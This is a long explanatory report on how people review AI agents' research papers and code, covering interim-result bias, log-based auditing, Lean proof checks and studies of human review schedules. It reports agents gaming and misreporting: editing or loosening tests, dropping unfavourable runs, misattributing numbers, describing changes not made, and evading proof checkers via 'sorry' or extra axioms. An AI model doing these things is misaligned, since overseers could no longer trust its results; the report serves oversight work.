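In the X-ray experiment, a few lines of code can stop the run if a patient appears in both the training and test data. A program can also count the tuning trials for each method and block any beyond the limit of 20. These checks take some time to write but work on every later run, at any hour. They should run outside the agent's workspace, so that the agent can't edit them.

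Code can only enforce a rule that someone has stated precisely. It can compare patient numbers, but it can't easily tell whether a 90-second boundary separates composed music from improvisation. In *The Machine in the Lab*, Meiklejohn reports that a wrong interpretation of the audio passed every check in a later review system. This is one developer's account of one project, but similar failures are easy to imagine in other pipelines. A reviewer who has automated the simple checks can spend the time saved on checking interpretations.

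### How looking at interim results adds bias

Mid-run review also creates a risk specific to research, which is that chance can be mistaken for a finding. This can happen when a run compares A with B and a reviewer who sees that A is behind changes the experiment. It can also happen when a reviewer stops the run because A is ahead, which statisticians call optional stopping.

Suppose A and B are equally accurate, and the agent scores the 2,000 test scans in five batches of 400. After each batch, the reviewer tests all the results so far at the usual 5% significance level and stops if the difference is significant. A single test at the end would give a false positive 5% of the time, but testing after each batch raises the rate to 14.2%.

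The overall false positive rate rises because each look is another chance to be fooled. With two equally spaced looks, each has a 5% chance of a false positive. The second look includes the data from the first, so the two often agree, and the combined rate is 8.3% instead of the nearly 10% that independent looks would give. The table gives the rates for more looks and the stricter threshold that would bring the overall rate back to 5%.

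| Number of looks | False-positive rate when each look uses 5% | Threshold per look for an overall rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 19.3% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 0.8% |

Early stopping also exaggerates leads. If exactly one of the two methods is right on 8% of scans, the gap has to reach about 2.8 points to be significant after 400 scans, compared with 1.2 points after 2,000. Any run that stops at the first look will therefore show a lead of at least 2.8 points, even if the true lead is half a point.

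Redirecting the work can be worse than stopping it, because each new attempt is another chance for a false positive. If the reviewer responds to each disappointing result by asking for a new version of the experiment with fresh test data, and each version has a 5% false positive rate, five attempts have a 22.6% chance of producing at least one false positive (1 − 0.95⁵). Reusing the same test scans would make the attempts more alike and usually lower that figure, but it would still be above 5%. Readers can't correct for this if the write-up describes only the last version.

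Clinical trials face the same problem, since doctors can't ethically ignore early signs that a treatment is harming people or working very well. Researchers therefore decide before the trial how often they will look and what result would justify stopping. The Pocock boundary uses the same strict threshold at every look, as in the last column of the table. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary makes early stopping very difficult and leaves the final test almost unchanged. With five looks, it requires a p-value below about 0.00001 at the first look and about 0.04 at the last.

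Large trials often have a separate data monitoring committee. Its members see the results for each treatment group, while the people running the trial usually don't. The committee can recommend stopping the trial if a treatment is clearly effective, harmful or unlikely to show a benefit. The investigators still manage the trial, but they can't adjust it based on which group is doing better.

A research team can copy this arrangement with little effort. The person steering the agent can look at crashes, costs, data counts and whether both methods are training properly. A script or a colleague keeps the comparison between A and B hidden from that person and reports only "continue" or "stop", according to a rule in the specification. Any fix made after the person steering has seen the comparison requires new test data, as does a late change to the specification.

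Many agent systems have stopping rules, but these mostly limit resource use. The agent in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) stops when it reaches a limit on time, money or successful runs, when three proposals in a row fail, or when its best score reaches a target. Stopping at a target score is a sensible way to end a search, but the team needs a separate test before reporting the winning score.

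The agent in the *Pando* run noticed that the same code could score 83.5% in one quick test and 77.3% in another, so it switched to a larger test and repeated it. It ran its method on the 66 reserved models only twice in 78 experiments and didn't use those results to guide its work. Meiklejohn also used untouched data, testing SetScope on a concert that hadn't yet taken place during development. The tool named the right song at least once for 10 of the 12 performances. If the results from that concert guide later changes, the next test will need a new concert.

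## Reviewing the finished output

At the end of a run, an agent may hand over only a paper, or it may also include the code, logs and data. These materials matter a great deal because many errors made during a run leave no trace in the paper's text. For a coding task, the reviewer usually gets the changed lines, a description and the test results.

### The paper alone and the paper with its logs

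Luo and colleagues measured how much the extra material helps. They used projects from Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist, the two agents in their pitfall tests, to assemble 200 cases for each of four flaws, with the flaw present in half of the cases. Some flaws, such as data leakage and misuse of metrics, were rare or absent in the agents' own work, so the researchers planted them. To plant a leak, they changed the code so that the training data included the test set, then edited the logs to match.

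The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model from 2025, and the test had no human auditors for comparison. For each case, the model received the task description, the paper and rules for spotting one flaw, and answered yes or no on whether the flaw was present. In a second condition, it also received the logs and code. It was right 51.4% of the time with the paper alone, about the same as a coin toss, and 74.0% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

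| Flaw | Caught, paper alone | Caught, with logs and code | False alarms, paper alone | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmark | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Selection on test scores | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
| All four | 47.0% | 78.3% | 44.3% | 30.0% |

Accuracy improved most for data leakage and misuse of metrics, the two flaws the researchers describe as planted. A person who edits a log to plant a flaw may leave a clearer trail than an agent would, so 74% could be too high for flaws that arise naturally. The auditor also knew which flaw to look for, unlike a reviewer of a real paper. But a current model would probably do better with the same logs. A better model would help less if it saw only the paper, because a paper that presents one clean comparison contains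 no evidence of the forty discarded ones.

The false alarms matter when flaws are less common than in this test. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers have a particular flaw. At the overall rates in the table, an auditor with logs and code would flag 78 of them, along with 270 sound papers. A person who read only the flagged papers would read about a third of the total and see most of the flawed ones, though fewer than one flag in four would be right. An auditor with only the paper would flag 47 flawed papers and 399 sound ones. Flagged papers would then be hardly more likely to be flawed than unflagged ones, so reading them would be little better than choosing papers at random.

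### Why polish no longer signals care

Reviewers used to be able to judge a study partly by its writing. A clear, complete manuscript took months to write, and someone who put in that time had probably also taken care over the experiment. Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that this link no longer holds, because anyone can now use AI to produce competent academic prose at any length.

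In an automated pipeline, the writing stage runs whether or not the earlier stages went well. The agent can write the same smooth paragraph whether a 91% score came from a fair test or a leaky one. If a paper mentions five training runs in the abstract and three in a table, there is a problem somewhere. But a lack of contradictions is only weak evidence that the agent ran the experiment properly.

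Kostakos proposes replacing the paper with a 1,500-word brief and an unlimited appendix. Human reviewers would read the brief and judge whether the work is worthwhile and the approach convincing. Models would check the appendix by rerunning the code and recomputing the statistics, and reviewers would see the models' checklist beside the brief. The proposal comes from an opinion piece without data, and it leaves open who would audit the models.

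It would also remove people almost entirely from the search for misleading results, which seems premature. Even with the full record, the auditor tested by Luo and colleagues missed more than a fifth of the flawed projects. The better part of the idea is to keep the quality of the prose from influencing the review, and a reviewer can already do that by reading the prose last.

### A reading order for a paper

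The reading order below is a judgment based on the errors that earlier audits found in agents' papers, since none of those audits compared one order with another. The X-ray experiment shows how each step works.

1. **Claims against logged numbers.** The reviewer lists the few claims that a reader would remember, such as "A scored 91% and B scored 89%", and finds each number in the result files. It isn't enough for 91% to appear somewhere. The file must show that it came from method A, on the test scans, in one of the final runs, because agents often attach real numbers to the wrong experiment.
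2. **Number of attempts.** The specification allowed five final training runs per method. If the job records show nine for A and five for B, the agent has probably dropped four of A's. When runs vary with a standard deviation of one percentage point, averaging the best five of nine adds about 0.65 points to A's score, or a third of its lead.
3. **Data actually used.** The reviewer opens the code that loads the scans and checks the count in the logs. There should be 2,000 test scans, one per patient, from the hospital that the paper names. This step finds the undisclosed subsets and synthetic datasets that agents sometimes substitute.
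4. **Prose.** Now the reviewer reads the paper and compares its conclusions with the ones the specification permits. If the interval for A's lead includes zero, the abstract can't say that A is better.

The first three steps have definite answers, and any one of them can end the review early. A program can do much of the searching and counting. The fourth step requires a reviewer who knows the field, and they can read more critically after seeing what the agent actually ran.

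Luo and colleagues point out that reviewers can detect selection from the logs, which show every result the agent had to choose from, and leakage from the code. A reviewer who can get only one of the two should therefore ask for the logs when the agent was optimizing a score, and for the code when the result looks too good.

### A reading order for a pull request

The reviewer should look at changes to the tests first. Test results are the main evidence that the code works, and an agent that edits the tests changes what a pass means. Warning signs include deleted or newly skipped tests, looser limits, and stand-ins that replace the component under test. In the patient-search example, the agent might raise the time limit from 200 to 400 milliseconds, so that every test would pass even though the search was too slow.

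Next, the reviewer rereads the issue and checks whether the changed code does what the issue requires. The reviewer can read the agent's description afterward, because agents sometimes describe changes that aren't in the code.

The remaining time should go to the code that could do the most damage. Osmani cites CodeRabbit's comparison of 470 open-source pull requests, in which changes co-written by AI had about 75% more logic and correctness problems and 1.5 to 2 times as many security problems. The figures come from a vendor and date from December 2025, so the exact ratios may not hold for current agents, but they still suggest looking at logic and security. In the patient search, the riskiest lines control who may open a cached record, and an error there would be worse than a slow search.

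A reviewer should also look at code that the agent didn't change. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, grades agents on "thoroughness". In some cases, the instructions identify a bug in one part of the code but don't mention that the same bug exists in a parallel part. If an agent fixes stale results in the search by name but not in the search by date of birth, every line in the pull request can be correct while users still see old records.

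### Changes that pass the tests but wouldn't be merged

Automated tests are the easiest way to check finished code, so it helps to know how often an experienced person would reject a change that passes them. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a study of this by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. Four maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project's code, reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for three open-source projects without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. Nearly all of these changes had passed the automated grader of SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark.

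The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR attributes the shortfall to noise in human judgment and adjusts for it by dividing each agent's acceptance rate by 68%, so an agent with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

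The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a change: poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to fix the problem. Only the last two clearly count as misleading results under the definition used here. Code that works but ignores the project's conventions is annoying to edit, but it doesn't give anyone a false belief about what the software does. The headline figure of one half therefore overstates how many misleading changes a reviewer would stop. The study does show that people can find functional faults by reading code, since the maintainers worked without the projects' usual automated checks.

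The agents in METR's study had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of better work. Newer benchmarks have moved toward the maintainers' standard. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of Cognition's benchmark, which tests whether a maintainer would merge the change. For version 2.0, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task.

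Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score on version 2.0, 45.5%, when it came out in October 2026, and Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. A solution gets zero if it fails any blocking requirement and otherwise gets a weighted score for how many requirements it meets, so these scores aren't merge rates.

Cognition also found problems in code that people had already approved. While preparing reference solutions, its reviewers often found edge cases that the original developers had missed, and in 80% of the tasks the reference solution differs from the change the project had merged. In one task, an auditing agent found a security hole in the original code. A merge is therefore weaker evidence of correctness than it seems, and METR's maintainers may have been right to reject some of the merged changes.

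### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

Mathematics is a good test of late review because a written proof contains its own evidence. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting solutions or progress on 372 open problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them within a day because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one manuscript and invalidated a construction that the other two relied on.

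The three misleading results came from one mistake, so a reviewer who found it in the first manuscript would have prevented them all. When there are too many papers to read, reviewers should start with the ones that other papers depend on. A program can identify those papers from the references.

In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 14 further proofs that had needed repairs by October 10, and called this normal for research at the frontier. The three withdrawals and 14 repairs among 722 manuscripts may understate the error rate, because they include only errors that someone had found in the first four days. At 20 hours per manuscript, an expert would need about 14,400 hours, or seven years of full-time work, to read them all.

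Proof-checking software can replace much of that reading. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematicians' blog post, about 45% of the manuscripts came with some code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The three withdrawn papers had no Lean code.

OpenAI published much less about how the model reached its results. Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. A valid proof stays valid however many attempts failed before it, so this gap is less serious than it would be in an experiment, where a result chosen from many attempts may be luck. For proofs, the attempts matter only for claims about the model, such as how often it succeeds. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and reported solutions or progress on roughly 9% of them.

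### What a proof checker settles

To use Lean, someone writes the definitions, the theorem and then the proof in its formal language. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. The kernel would normally reject a proof with a sign error like the one in the withdrawn papers. Epoch AI states that "an accepted proof is a proof", and for this reason requires Lean proofs in its benchmark of open Erdős problems.

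A reviewer still has to confirm that the kernel checked the whole proof. An AI rewarded for passing the checker has a reason to look for ways around it, and Xena recommends testing AI-written Lean code before trusting it. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* gives examples of such tests for an earlier release. One is to search for the word "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without proof. Another is to list the axioms, since an author can declare an extra one that assumes the difficult part. A third is to look for the command native_decide, which relies on compiled code instead of the kernel's checking. The ten main files passed all three tests.

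The kernel can also have faults. Xena mentions a past soundness bug in Lean, a flaw that could let it accept a false proof. Checking the proof with a second, independently written kernel greatly reduces this risk. All these tests are mechanical, so they take little human time.

People have to decide whether the formal statement matches the claim in the paper's title. According to noze, a mistake here produces no visible failure, only a theorem that is "true and off target". Suppose the conjecture is that two counts, a and b, are always equal, and someone writes it in Lean as a − b = 0. For whole numbers starting from zero, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, so the kernel would accept a proof that a is never larger than b, which is a weaker claim and could be far easier to prove.

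Sometimes the formal code omits the main result. theHigherGeometer (2026), on the social network Mathstodon, quotes Xena's count that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code never states the paper's main theorem. For example, Paper 194 presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, an impressive but smaller result. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, so the risk is that readers will see a Lean file and assume it does.

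The same caution applies to OpenAI's work on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. In December 2026 the company posted six papers and a Lean proof. A single exception would disprove the conjecture, and according to a public build report, Lean accepted the proof of one. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the papers make broader claims, including that there are infinitely many exceptions. A reviewer should match each claim in a paper to a theorem in the code and review any unmatched claims as they would without a formal proof.

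Comparing a formal statement with the original problem is much faster than checking a proof. If each comparison takes an hour, one person would need about six weeks to compare the roughly 250 OpenAI theorems whose code states the main result. Some would take far longer, because the reviewer must also read every unfamiliar definition that the statement uses. By October 10, according to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena wrote that no one had systematically run the recommended tests on the release either.

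Checking a proof also doesn't show whether the result is important. Epoch AI tried to choose problems of mathematical interest but warns that a solution need not contain significant new ideas. Importance affects how much attention a paper deserves but has little to do with whether the paper misleads anyone.

Experiments have no equivalent of the kernel. The closest check is to rerun the code on the same data, which shows whether the numbers can be reproduced, but not whether the comparison is fair.

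### What AI reviewers add

A person with too many papers to review may want an AI model to review them first. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, tested how useful such reviews are. They recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers in Nature and related journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and some from three AI models. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence in the review.

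GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did about as well as the top-rated human. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported.

This comparison measures the average quality of criticisms, not the usefulness of the whole review. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper and made 4.2 on average, while the human reviewers had no limit and averaged 8.8. Five selected criticisms will usually look better on average than a full list that also points out typos. The longer review can still be more useful, because nine criticisms of which half are good contain more good points than four of which 60% are good.

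About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were ones that no human reviewer had made. One reason is that the models could open the source code, which people short of time often skip. In a paper on molecular simulation, an AI reviewer found that the program passed its data to a standard equation solver without checking for a condition that makes the solver fail. The reviewer quoted the line of code and the solver's documentation, then ran a small example that crashed.

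The AI reviewers also repeated each other. In pairs of AI reviewers, 21.0% of the criticisms overlapped, compared with 3.1% in pairs of human reviewers. A second AI reviewer therefore adds less than a second person would, though most of its points are still new. The larger concern is problems that all the models miss, which a measure of overlapping criticisms can't detect.

Kim and colleagues identified 16 recurring weaknesses in the models that the human reviewers didn't share. Three account for most of the incorrect criticisms: the models knew too little about the methods of a particular subfield, lost track of material spread across long papers and supplements, and treated minor issues as serious. This suggests having the AI reviewer go through the code and the supplement, and having a specialist decide which of its objections would trouble someone in the field. For the X-ray paper, a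 model could check every number against the files, but a radiologist would know whether the labels reflect how doctors diagnose the disease.

The study has no catch rate for either kind of reviewer, because nobody knew how many errors the 82 papers contained. Also, people wrote the papers for selective journals, and the reviewers had no agent logs. The models date from late 2025, so current ones may have fewer of these weaknesses. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should complement people rather than replace them, which fits their results.

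Human verdicts are unreliable too. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in which two committees independently reviewed the same papers. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A reviewer's list of specific faults is therefore more useful than the overall verdict, and someone else can check each item.

### Evidence the run never produced

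A late reviewer can examine only what the run left behind. Suppose the X-ray agent used 500 test scans and reported in its paper that A classified 455 correctly and B classified 445. Those totals don't show how strong the evidence is, because that depends on how often the two methods were wrong on the same scans. If B made every mistake A made plus ten more, A alone was right on ten scans and B alone on none. A split that one-sided would happen by chance about 0.2% of the time if the methods were equally good. If the two never made a mistake on the same scan, A alone was right on 55 scans and B alone on 45, and a gap at least that large would happen by chance about 37% of the time.

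If the agent saved its prediction for every scan, a reviewer can settle this in a minute. If it saved only the trained models, someone can run them on the scans again. If it saved neither, someone has to retrain the methods, and until then the paper can report only that method A got ten more scans right.

Some gaps are harder to fill. If the agent removed the patient numbers while preparing the images and nobody kept the originals, a reviewer can't easily tell whether one patient's scans appear in both training and test data. If it trained each method only once, the reviewer can't tell from the record how much the scores vary between runs. If it used every available scan while choosing its method, no untouched data remain for a final test, so the team has to collect more.

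Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their detection method may miss flaws that never appear in the logs. If an agent looks at the test answers through a tool that keeps no record, even a very capable auditor will have nothing to find. In each of these cases, more reading won't help, but the reviewer can reject the paper, narrow its claims or request another run.

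## Experiments that compare early, middle and late review

Testing whether an hour of review does more good early or late requires reviewing the same kind of work at different stages and counting the errors that get through each time. Few studies come close to this. Registered Reports differ from ordinary papers in more than the timing of review, so comparing the two can't settle the question.

### Seven schedules on ten topics

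In the most direct comparison, Liu and colleagues ran AutoResearchClaw, the 23-stage research pipeline, on ten small machine learning topics under seven schedules of human involvement. They scored each paper from 1 to 10 and counted it as accepted if it scored at least 5. They report acceptance as a share of valid papers, which inflates the rate for schedules where many runs produced no paper, so the last column shows acceptance as a share of all ten topics.

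| Where people stepped in | Stops per run | Valid papers | Mean quality | Accepted, share of valid | Accepted, of 10 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 8 | 4.03 | 25.0% | 2 |
| Three gates: literature, experiment design, final quality check | 3 | 10 | 5.03 | 50.0% | 5 |
| Six targeted points: literature, hypotheses, design, result analysis, draft, final quality check | 6 | 8 | 7.27 | 87.5% | 7 |
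| Phase boundaries | 8 | 7 | 4.86 | 42.9% | 3 |
| Every stage | 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 50.0% | 5 |
| Early only: literature, hypotheses, design | 3 | 8 | 4.28 | 37.5% | 3 |
| Late only: result analysis, draft, final quality check | 3 | 6 | 5.08 | 50.0% | 3 |

Three of the schedules have three stops each, so they differ only in where the stops fall. The schedules with early stops and with late stops each led to three accepted papers, and the one with stops spread over the whole run led to five.

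Early guidance mostly made experiments feasible. On one topic, it cut a design from 240 combinations of conditions to 60 and specified the statistical tests to use. But a sensible design didn't stop the agents from overstating their results later, and average quality was barely higher than with no review. Late guidance made the conclusions match the measurements and produced some of the best papers. It also left four topics without a valid paper, because a late reviewer can't supply results that the experiment never produced.

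Late-only review has the higher mean quality score, 5.08 against 4.28, but the lower one if missing papers count as zero (3.0 against 3.4). Neither average is a good measure of misleading results, because a run that produces no paper can't mislead anyone. Of the 13 runs without a valid paper, 11 stopped at the drafting stage, where AutoResearchClaw writes nothing if it has no usable measurements.

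None of the schedules has review only during the experiment. The late-only schedule begins with result analysis, after the experiment has run.

### How much ten topics can show

The largest gap in the table is between the six-point schedule, with seven accepted papers, and no review, with two. The evidence for a difference is strongest if the six-point schedule also succeeded on both topics that succeeded without review, and in that case the two schedules differ on only five topics. Five coin tosses all land the same way one time in 16, so this evidence is suggestive but not strong. Chance could easily produce the gap between five accepted papers and three.

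Liu and colleagues ran each topic once per schedule, and another of their experiments shows how much a single run's score depends on chance. They ran the pipeline three times on each of the same ten topics without human involvement and kept the best-scoring paper for each topic. Mean quality rose to 5.62, higher than with three gates or with a stop at every stage. Picking the best of three inflates the score, but the increase shows that two runs of the same schedule can differ by as much as most of the schedules differ from each other.

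The result for every-stage review is puzzling. Liu and colleagues think that approvals at unimportant stages added noise. But their interventions were scripted, and any two schedules that stopped at the same stage received the same guidance there, so the every-stage schedule should have received everything the six-point schedule did, plus many approvals. It is hard to see how an approval could ruin a paper. Chance seems at least as likely an explanation, although the six-point schedule could also pause at other moments when the system was uncertain. Real reviewers might well do worse with 23 stops than with six because they get tired or stop reading, but that can't explain a result from scripted interventions.

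Because the interventions were scripted, the experiment also didn't measure how often reviewers catch problems or how many hours they spend. Every intervention arrived on time and contained useful advice, but a real reviewer at the experiment-design stage might have approved all 240 combinations.

The number of interventions is uncertain. The paper's table gives 6 per run for the targeted schedule and 23 for review at every stage, while the text gives 19 and 29. By the table's count, the three-gate schedule gained one accepted paper over no review for every 10 interventions, and the targeted schedule gained one for every 12. If the targeted schedule really involved 19 interventions per run, it gained one for every 38, and the three-gate schedule would be much more efficient.

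A smaller comparison has the same weakness, but more severely. Ye and colleagues scored one autonomous PaperClaw run and one human-guided run on a different topic, and both got 7.0. A separate autonomous draft that had stalled before measuring anything scored 3.0. They conclude that human steering mainly improves the weakest runs, which is plausible but based on only three papers.

### Eight identical results

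A paper's overall score can rise when its claims are false, as well as when its ideas are interesting. When Liu and colleagues removed the registry that checks a draft's numbers, accepted papers rose from three to five out of ten, but three of those five contained values that appear in no record.

A better measure would have to detect the kind of failure that occurred on one topic, where the agents had to compare methods of cross-validation. Cross-validation estimates how well a model will do on new data by repeatedly holding back part of the available data. With no human involvement, the pipeline tested eight methods and found exactly zero bias and zero variance for all of them. Something had clearly gone wrong with the experiment, yet the pipeline wrote a complete paper, and the registry passed it because the zeros were real outputs. A reader who trusted the paper would conclude that the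 choice of method makes no difference.

Under the six-point schedule, the agents received guidance to check that the methods gave different results, that the slowest method ran within the time limit, and that the logs supported every claim in the paper. The new experiment showed differences among nine methods, and the paper described its findings as exploratory.

This is a good argument for asking early what a broken experiment would look like, but a weaker one for human review, because the pipeline's own checker had already flagged the identical conditions and warned about the zero variance. The run continued anyway. Turning that warning into a hard stop would have prevented the paper without taking any of a reviewer's time.

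The pipeline's own final quality check gave the two papers scores of 4.0 and 8.0. That check is also one of the six points where human guidance entered. If it also produced the scores in the main table, human guidance influenced the grading itself under some of the schedules.

A separate test on 25 topics comes closer to measuring misleading results. AI graders read the code and records and judged, among other things, whether the conclusions followed from the measurements. The six-point schedule scored 0.523 on this measure, and full autonomy scored 0.442. The gaps were smaller for writing the code (0.968 and 0.938) and running it (0.578 and 0.562), so the guidance helped most with the conclusions. This test didn't include the early-only or late-only schedules.

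### Gates and fixed code in social science

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, ran a much larger experiment, with 280 runs of a social science pipeline. In each run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose a research question, used one of four population or health datasets to answer it, and wrote up the result. Unlike the unconstrained version, the full system, called HLER, prepares the data and estimates the effects with fixed R code instead of new code written by the model. It also requires a person to approve the research question, the identification strategy (the argument for reading a correlation as cause and effect) and the decision to publish.

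Three experts graded each run. They found a critical failure in 72 of 100 unconstrained runs and in 16 of 100 HLER runs, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The table counts each failed run once, under its most serious fault.

| Main fault | Unconstrained | HLER |
|---|---|---|
| Question that the data can't answer | 17 | 4 |
| Error in processing data or running code | 1 | 1 |
| Unsound case for cause and effect | 15 | 5 |
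| Invented references or facts | 21 | 3 |
| Text that doesn't match the results | 18 | 3 |
| Total | 72 | 16 |

Unanswerable questions and unsound causal arguments, which a reviewer can see before the analysis is finished, fell from 32 to 9. Invented references and misreported results, which appear only in the draft, fell from 39 to 6. You would expect both declines from gates at both ends of the pipeline, but the main experiment changed the gates and the code together, so it can't show which was responsible.

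To separate them, Zhu and colleagues ran another 80 studies, 20 for each combination.

| Failed runs, of 20 | With human gates | Without human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 4 (20%) | 7 (35%) |
| Code written by the model | 9 (45%) | 14 (70%) |

With the gates added, failures fell from 7 to 4 in the pipeline that already uses fixed code and from 14 to 9 in the pipeline where the model writes the code. If the gates had no effect, gaps at least this large would occur by chance about 48% and 20% of the time, respectively. The two pipelines combined had 21 failures out of 40 without gates and 13 out of 40 with them, a gap that would occur by chance roughly 12% of the time.

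Despite the paper's title, its ablation gives stronger evidence for fixed code than for human attention. Fixed code reduced failures from 23 to 11 out of 40, and a drop this large would happen by luck a little over 1% of the time if the code made no difference. It isn't obvious why the code helped so much, since data-processing errors were the main fault in only one run on each side of the main experiment. Perhaps the model reports results more accurately when a standard script produces them.

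The gates may still work. Reliably detecting a true drop from 35% to 20% would take about 140 runs per combination, and the experiment had only 20. Computing would be cheap at $0.80 to $1.50 per run, but having three experts grade every output would be expensive.

### Withheld papers

HLER's 16% failure rate also depends on a counting rule. Zhu and colleagues didn't count a run as a failure if the person at the gate refused to approve it. The experts judged that 35 of the 100 HLER runs made no credible case for cause and effect, but only 16 runs were recorded as failures. Under that rule, at least 19 of the flawed runs must have ended in a refusal.

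Not counting refusals as failures is reasonable for a team that wants to prevent misleading results, but it changes what the experiment shows. HLER still produced flawed work in at least 35 of 100 runs, and refusals account for at least a third of the 56-point improvement. A gate that refused everything would have a failure rate of zero, so the number of sound papers the gates turned away also matters, but Zhu and colleagues don't report it.

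The rule also weakens the blinding. The experts weren't supposed to know which system had produced a run, but a record that ended with a refusal could only have come from HLER.

One of the refusals shows how the gates and the automatic checks worked together. The pipeline proposed to measure whether a Chinese rural health insurance scheme had reduced inflammation by comparing rural and urban residents before and after the scheme began. This comparison is valid only if the two groups were following similar trends beforehand. The proposal passed the research-question gate, but the fixed code then tested the trends and found that they clearly differed. In early drafts, the model played down this problem and used smaller samples to try to save the result. Later rounds of AI review treated the problem more seriously, and a person declined to publish.

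Here, human review at the last gate stopped the error, using evidence from a test that ran much earlier. A rule that halts the run when the trends test fails might have avoided the work of writing up the result. The experiment can't show how often this happens, because Zhu and colleagues always used all three gates or none. They also didn't record how long people spent at each gate.

HLER's advantage was largest on the least familiar data, population registers from Qing-dynasty China, where failures fell from 88% to 16%. The smallest drop, from 64% to 20%, was on a standard survey of older Chinese adults. With only 25 runs per dataset and system, the difference between the two drops is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that review helps more when a model has seen little similar work in training.

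### Assumed catches in health-evidence work

*Where Must the Human Remain in the Loop?* fits the division into early, middle and late review most closely of the comparisons here, but it is the least like an experiment. Dhaundiyal, Prasad and colleagues presented it at the ISPOR Europe health economics conference in November 2026. They studied AI-assisted health technology assessment, which gathers evidence on whether a treatment is worth paying for. Experts found errors in 40 of 100 intermediate outputs from ten cancer-drug scenarios and rated 14 of those errors as material.

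| Review | Errors left | Material errors left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 14 |
| Final output only | 24 | 1 |
| Midpoint only | 14 | 0 |
| Every stage | 0 | 0 |

Dhaundiyal and colleagues decided in advance at which checkpoint a reviewer could reasonably identify each type of error, then counted an error as caught if the schedule included that checkpoint. They did not test whether reviewers actually caught the errors. The zero in the last row mostly reflects this assumption about checkpoints.

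At a more realistic catch rate, where reviewers find 60% of the errors that their checkpoint could reveal, about 30 errors remain after a final review, 24 after a midpoint review and 16 after review at every stage. About six material errors remain after either single review, so choosing between midpoint and final review makes little difference for the errors that do the most harm.

Reviewing every stage also takes more of the experts' time, and the study doesn't compare hours. If a team spread the same hours over all the stages and its catch rate dropped to 40% as a result, it would catch 16 errors, as many as a perfect final review would.

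The midpoint review did well on material errors because all 14 were visible by then. That may be typical of health-evidence work, where the choice of comparison treatment affects every later step. Material errors are less likely to all be visible by the midpoint in a pipeline whose agents attach real numbers to the wrong experiment while writing the paper. The authors all work for Evalueserve, a consultancy that may benefit from a finding that clients need experts at every stage. They call the study exploratory and list the trade-off between effort and errors avoided as future work.

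### When real people edit the plan

Live reviewers can make work worse as well as better. Experiments that script the reviews, or assume that reviewers catch errors, can't show this. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) recruited 248 people online to supervise an agent on six everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm or repaying a credit card. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could correct its actions step by step, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. The table shows how often the agent did the task correctly.

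| Task | Neither | Plan only | Steps only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six tasks | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |
| Exchange currency twice (flawed plan) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Change an alarm (sound plan) | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Plan a trip to Japan (sound plan, poor execution) | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |

The overall differences are too small to be statistically significant, but the individual tasks are informative. In the currency task, the agent's plan combined two transactions into one step, so the agent carried out only one of them. Supervising the steps couldn't fix this. People who could edit the plan sometimes fixed it, but nearly nine in ten of them still got the wrong result. In the travel task, the plan was fine, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request, and only people who supervised the steps could correct that.

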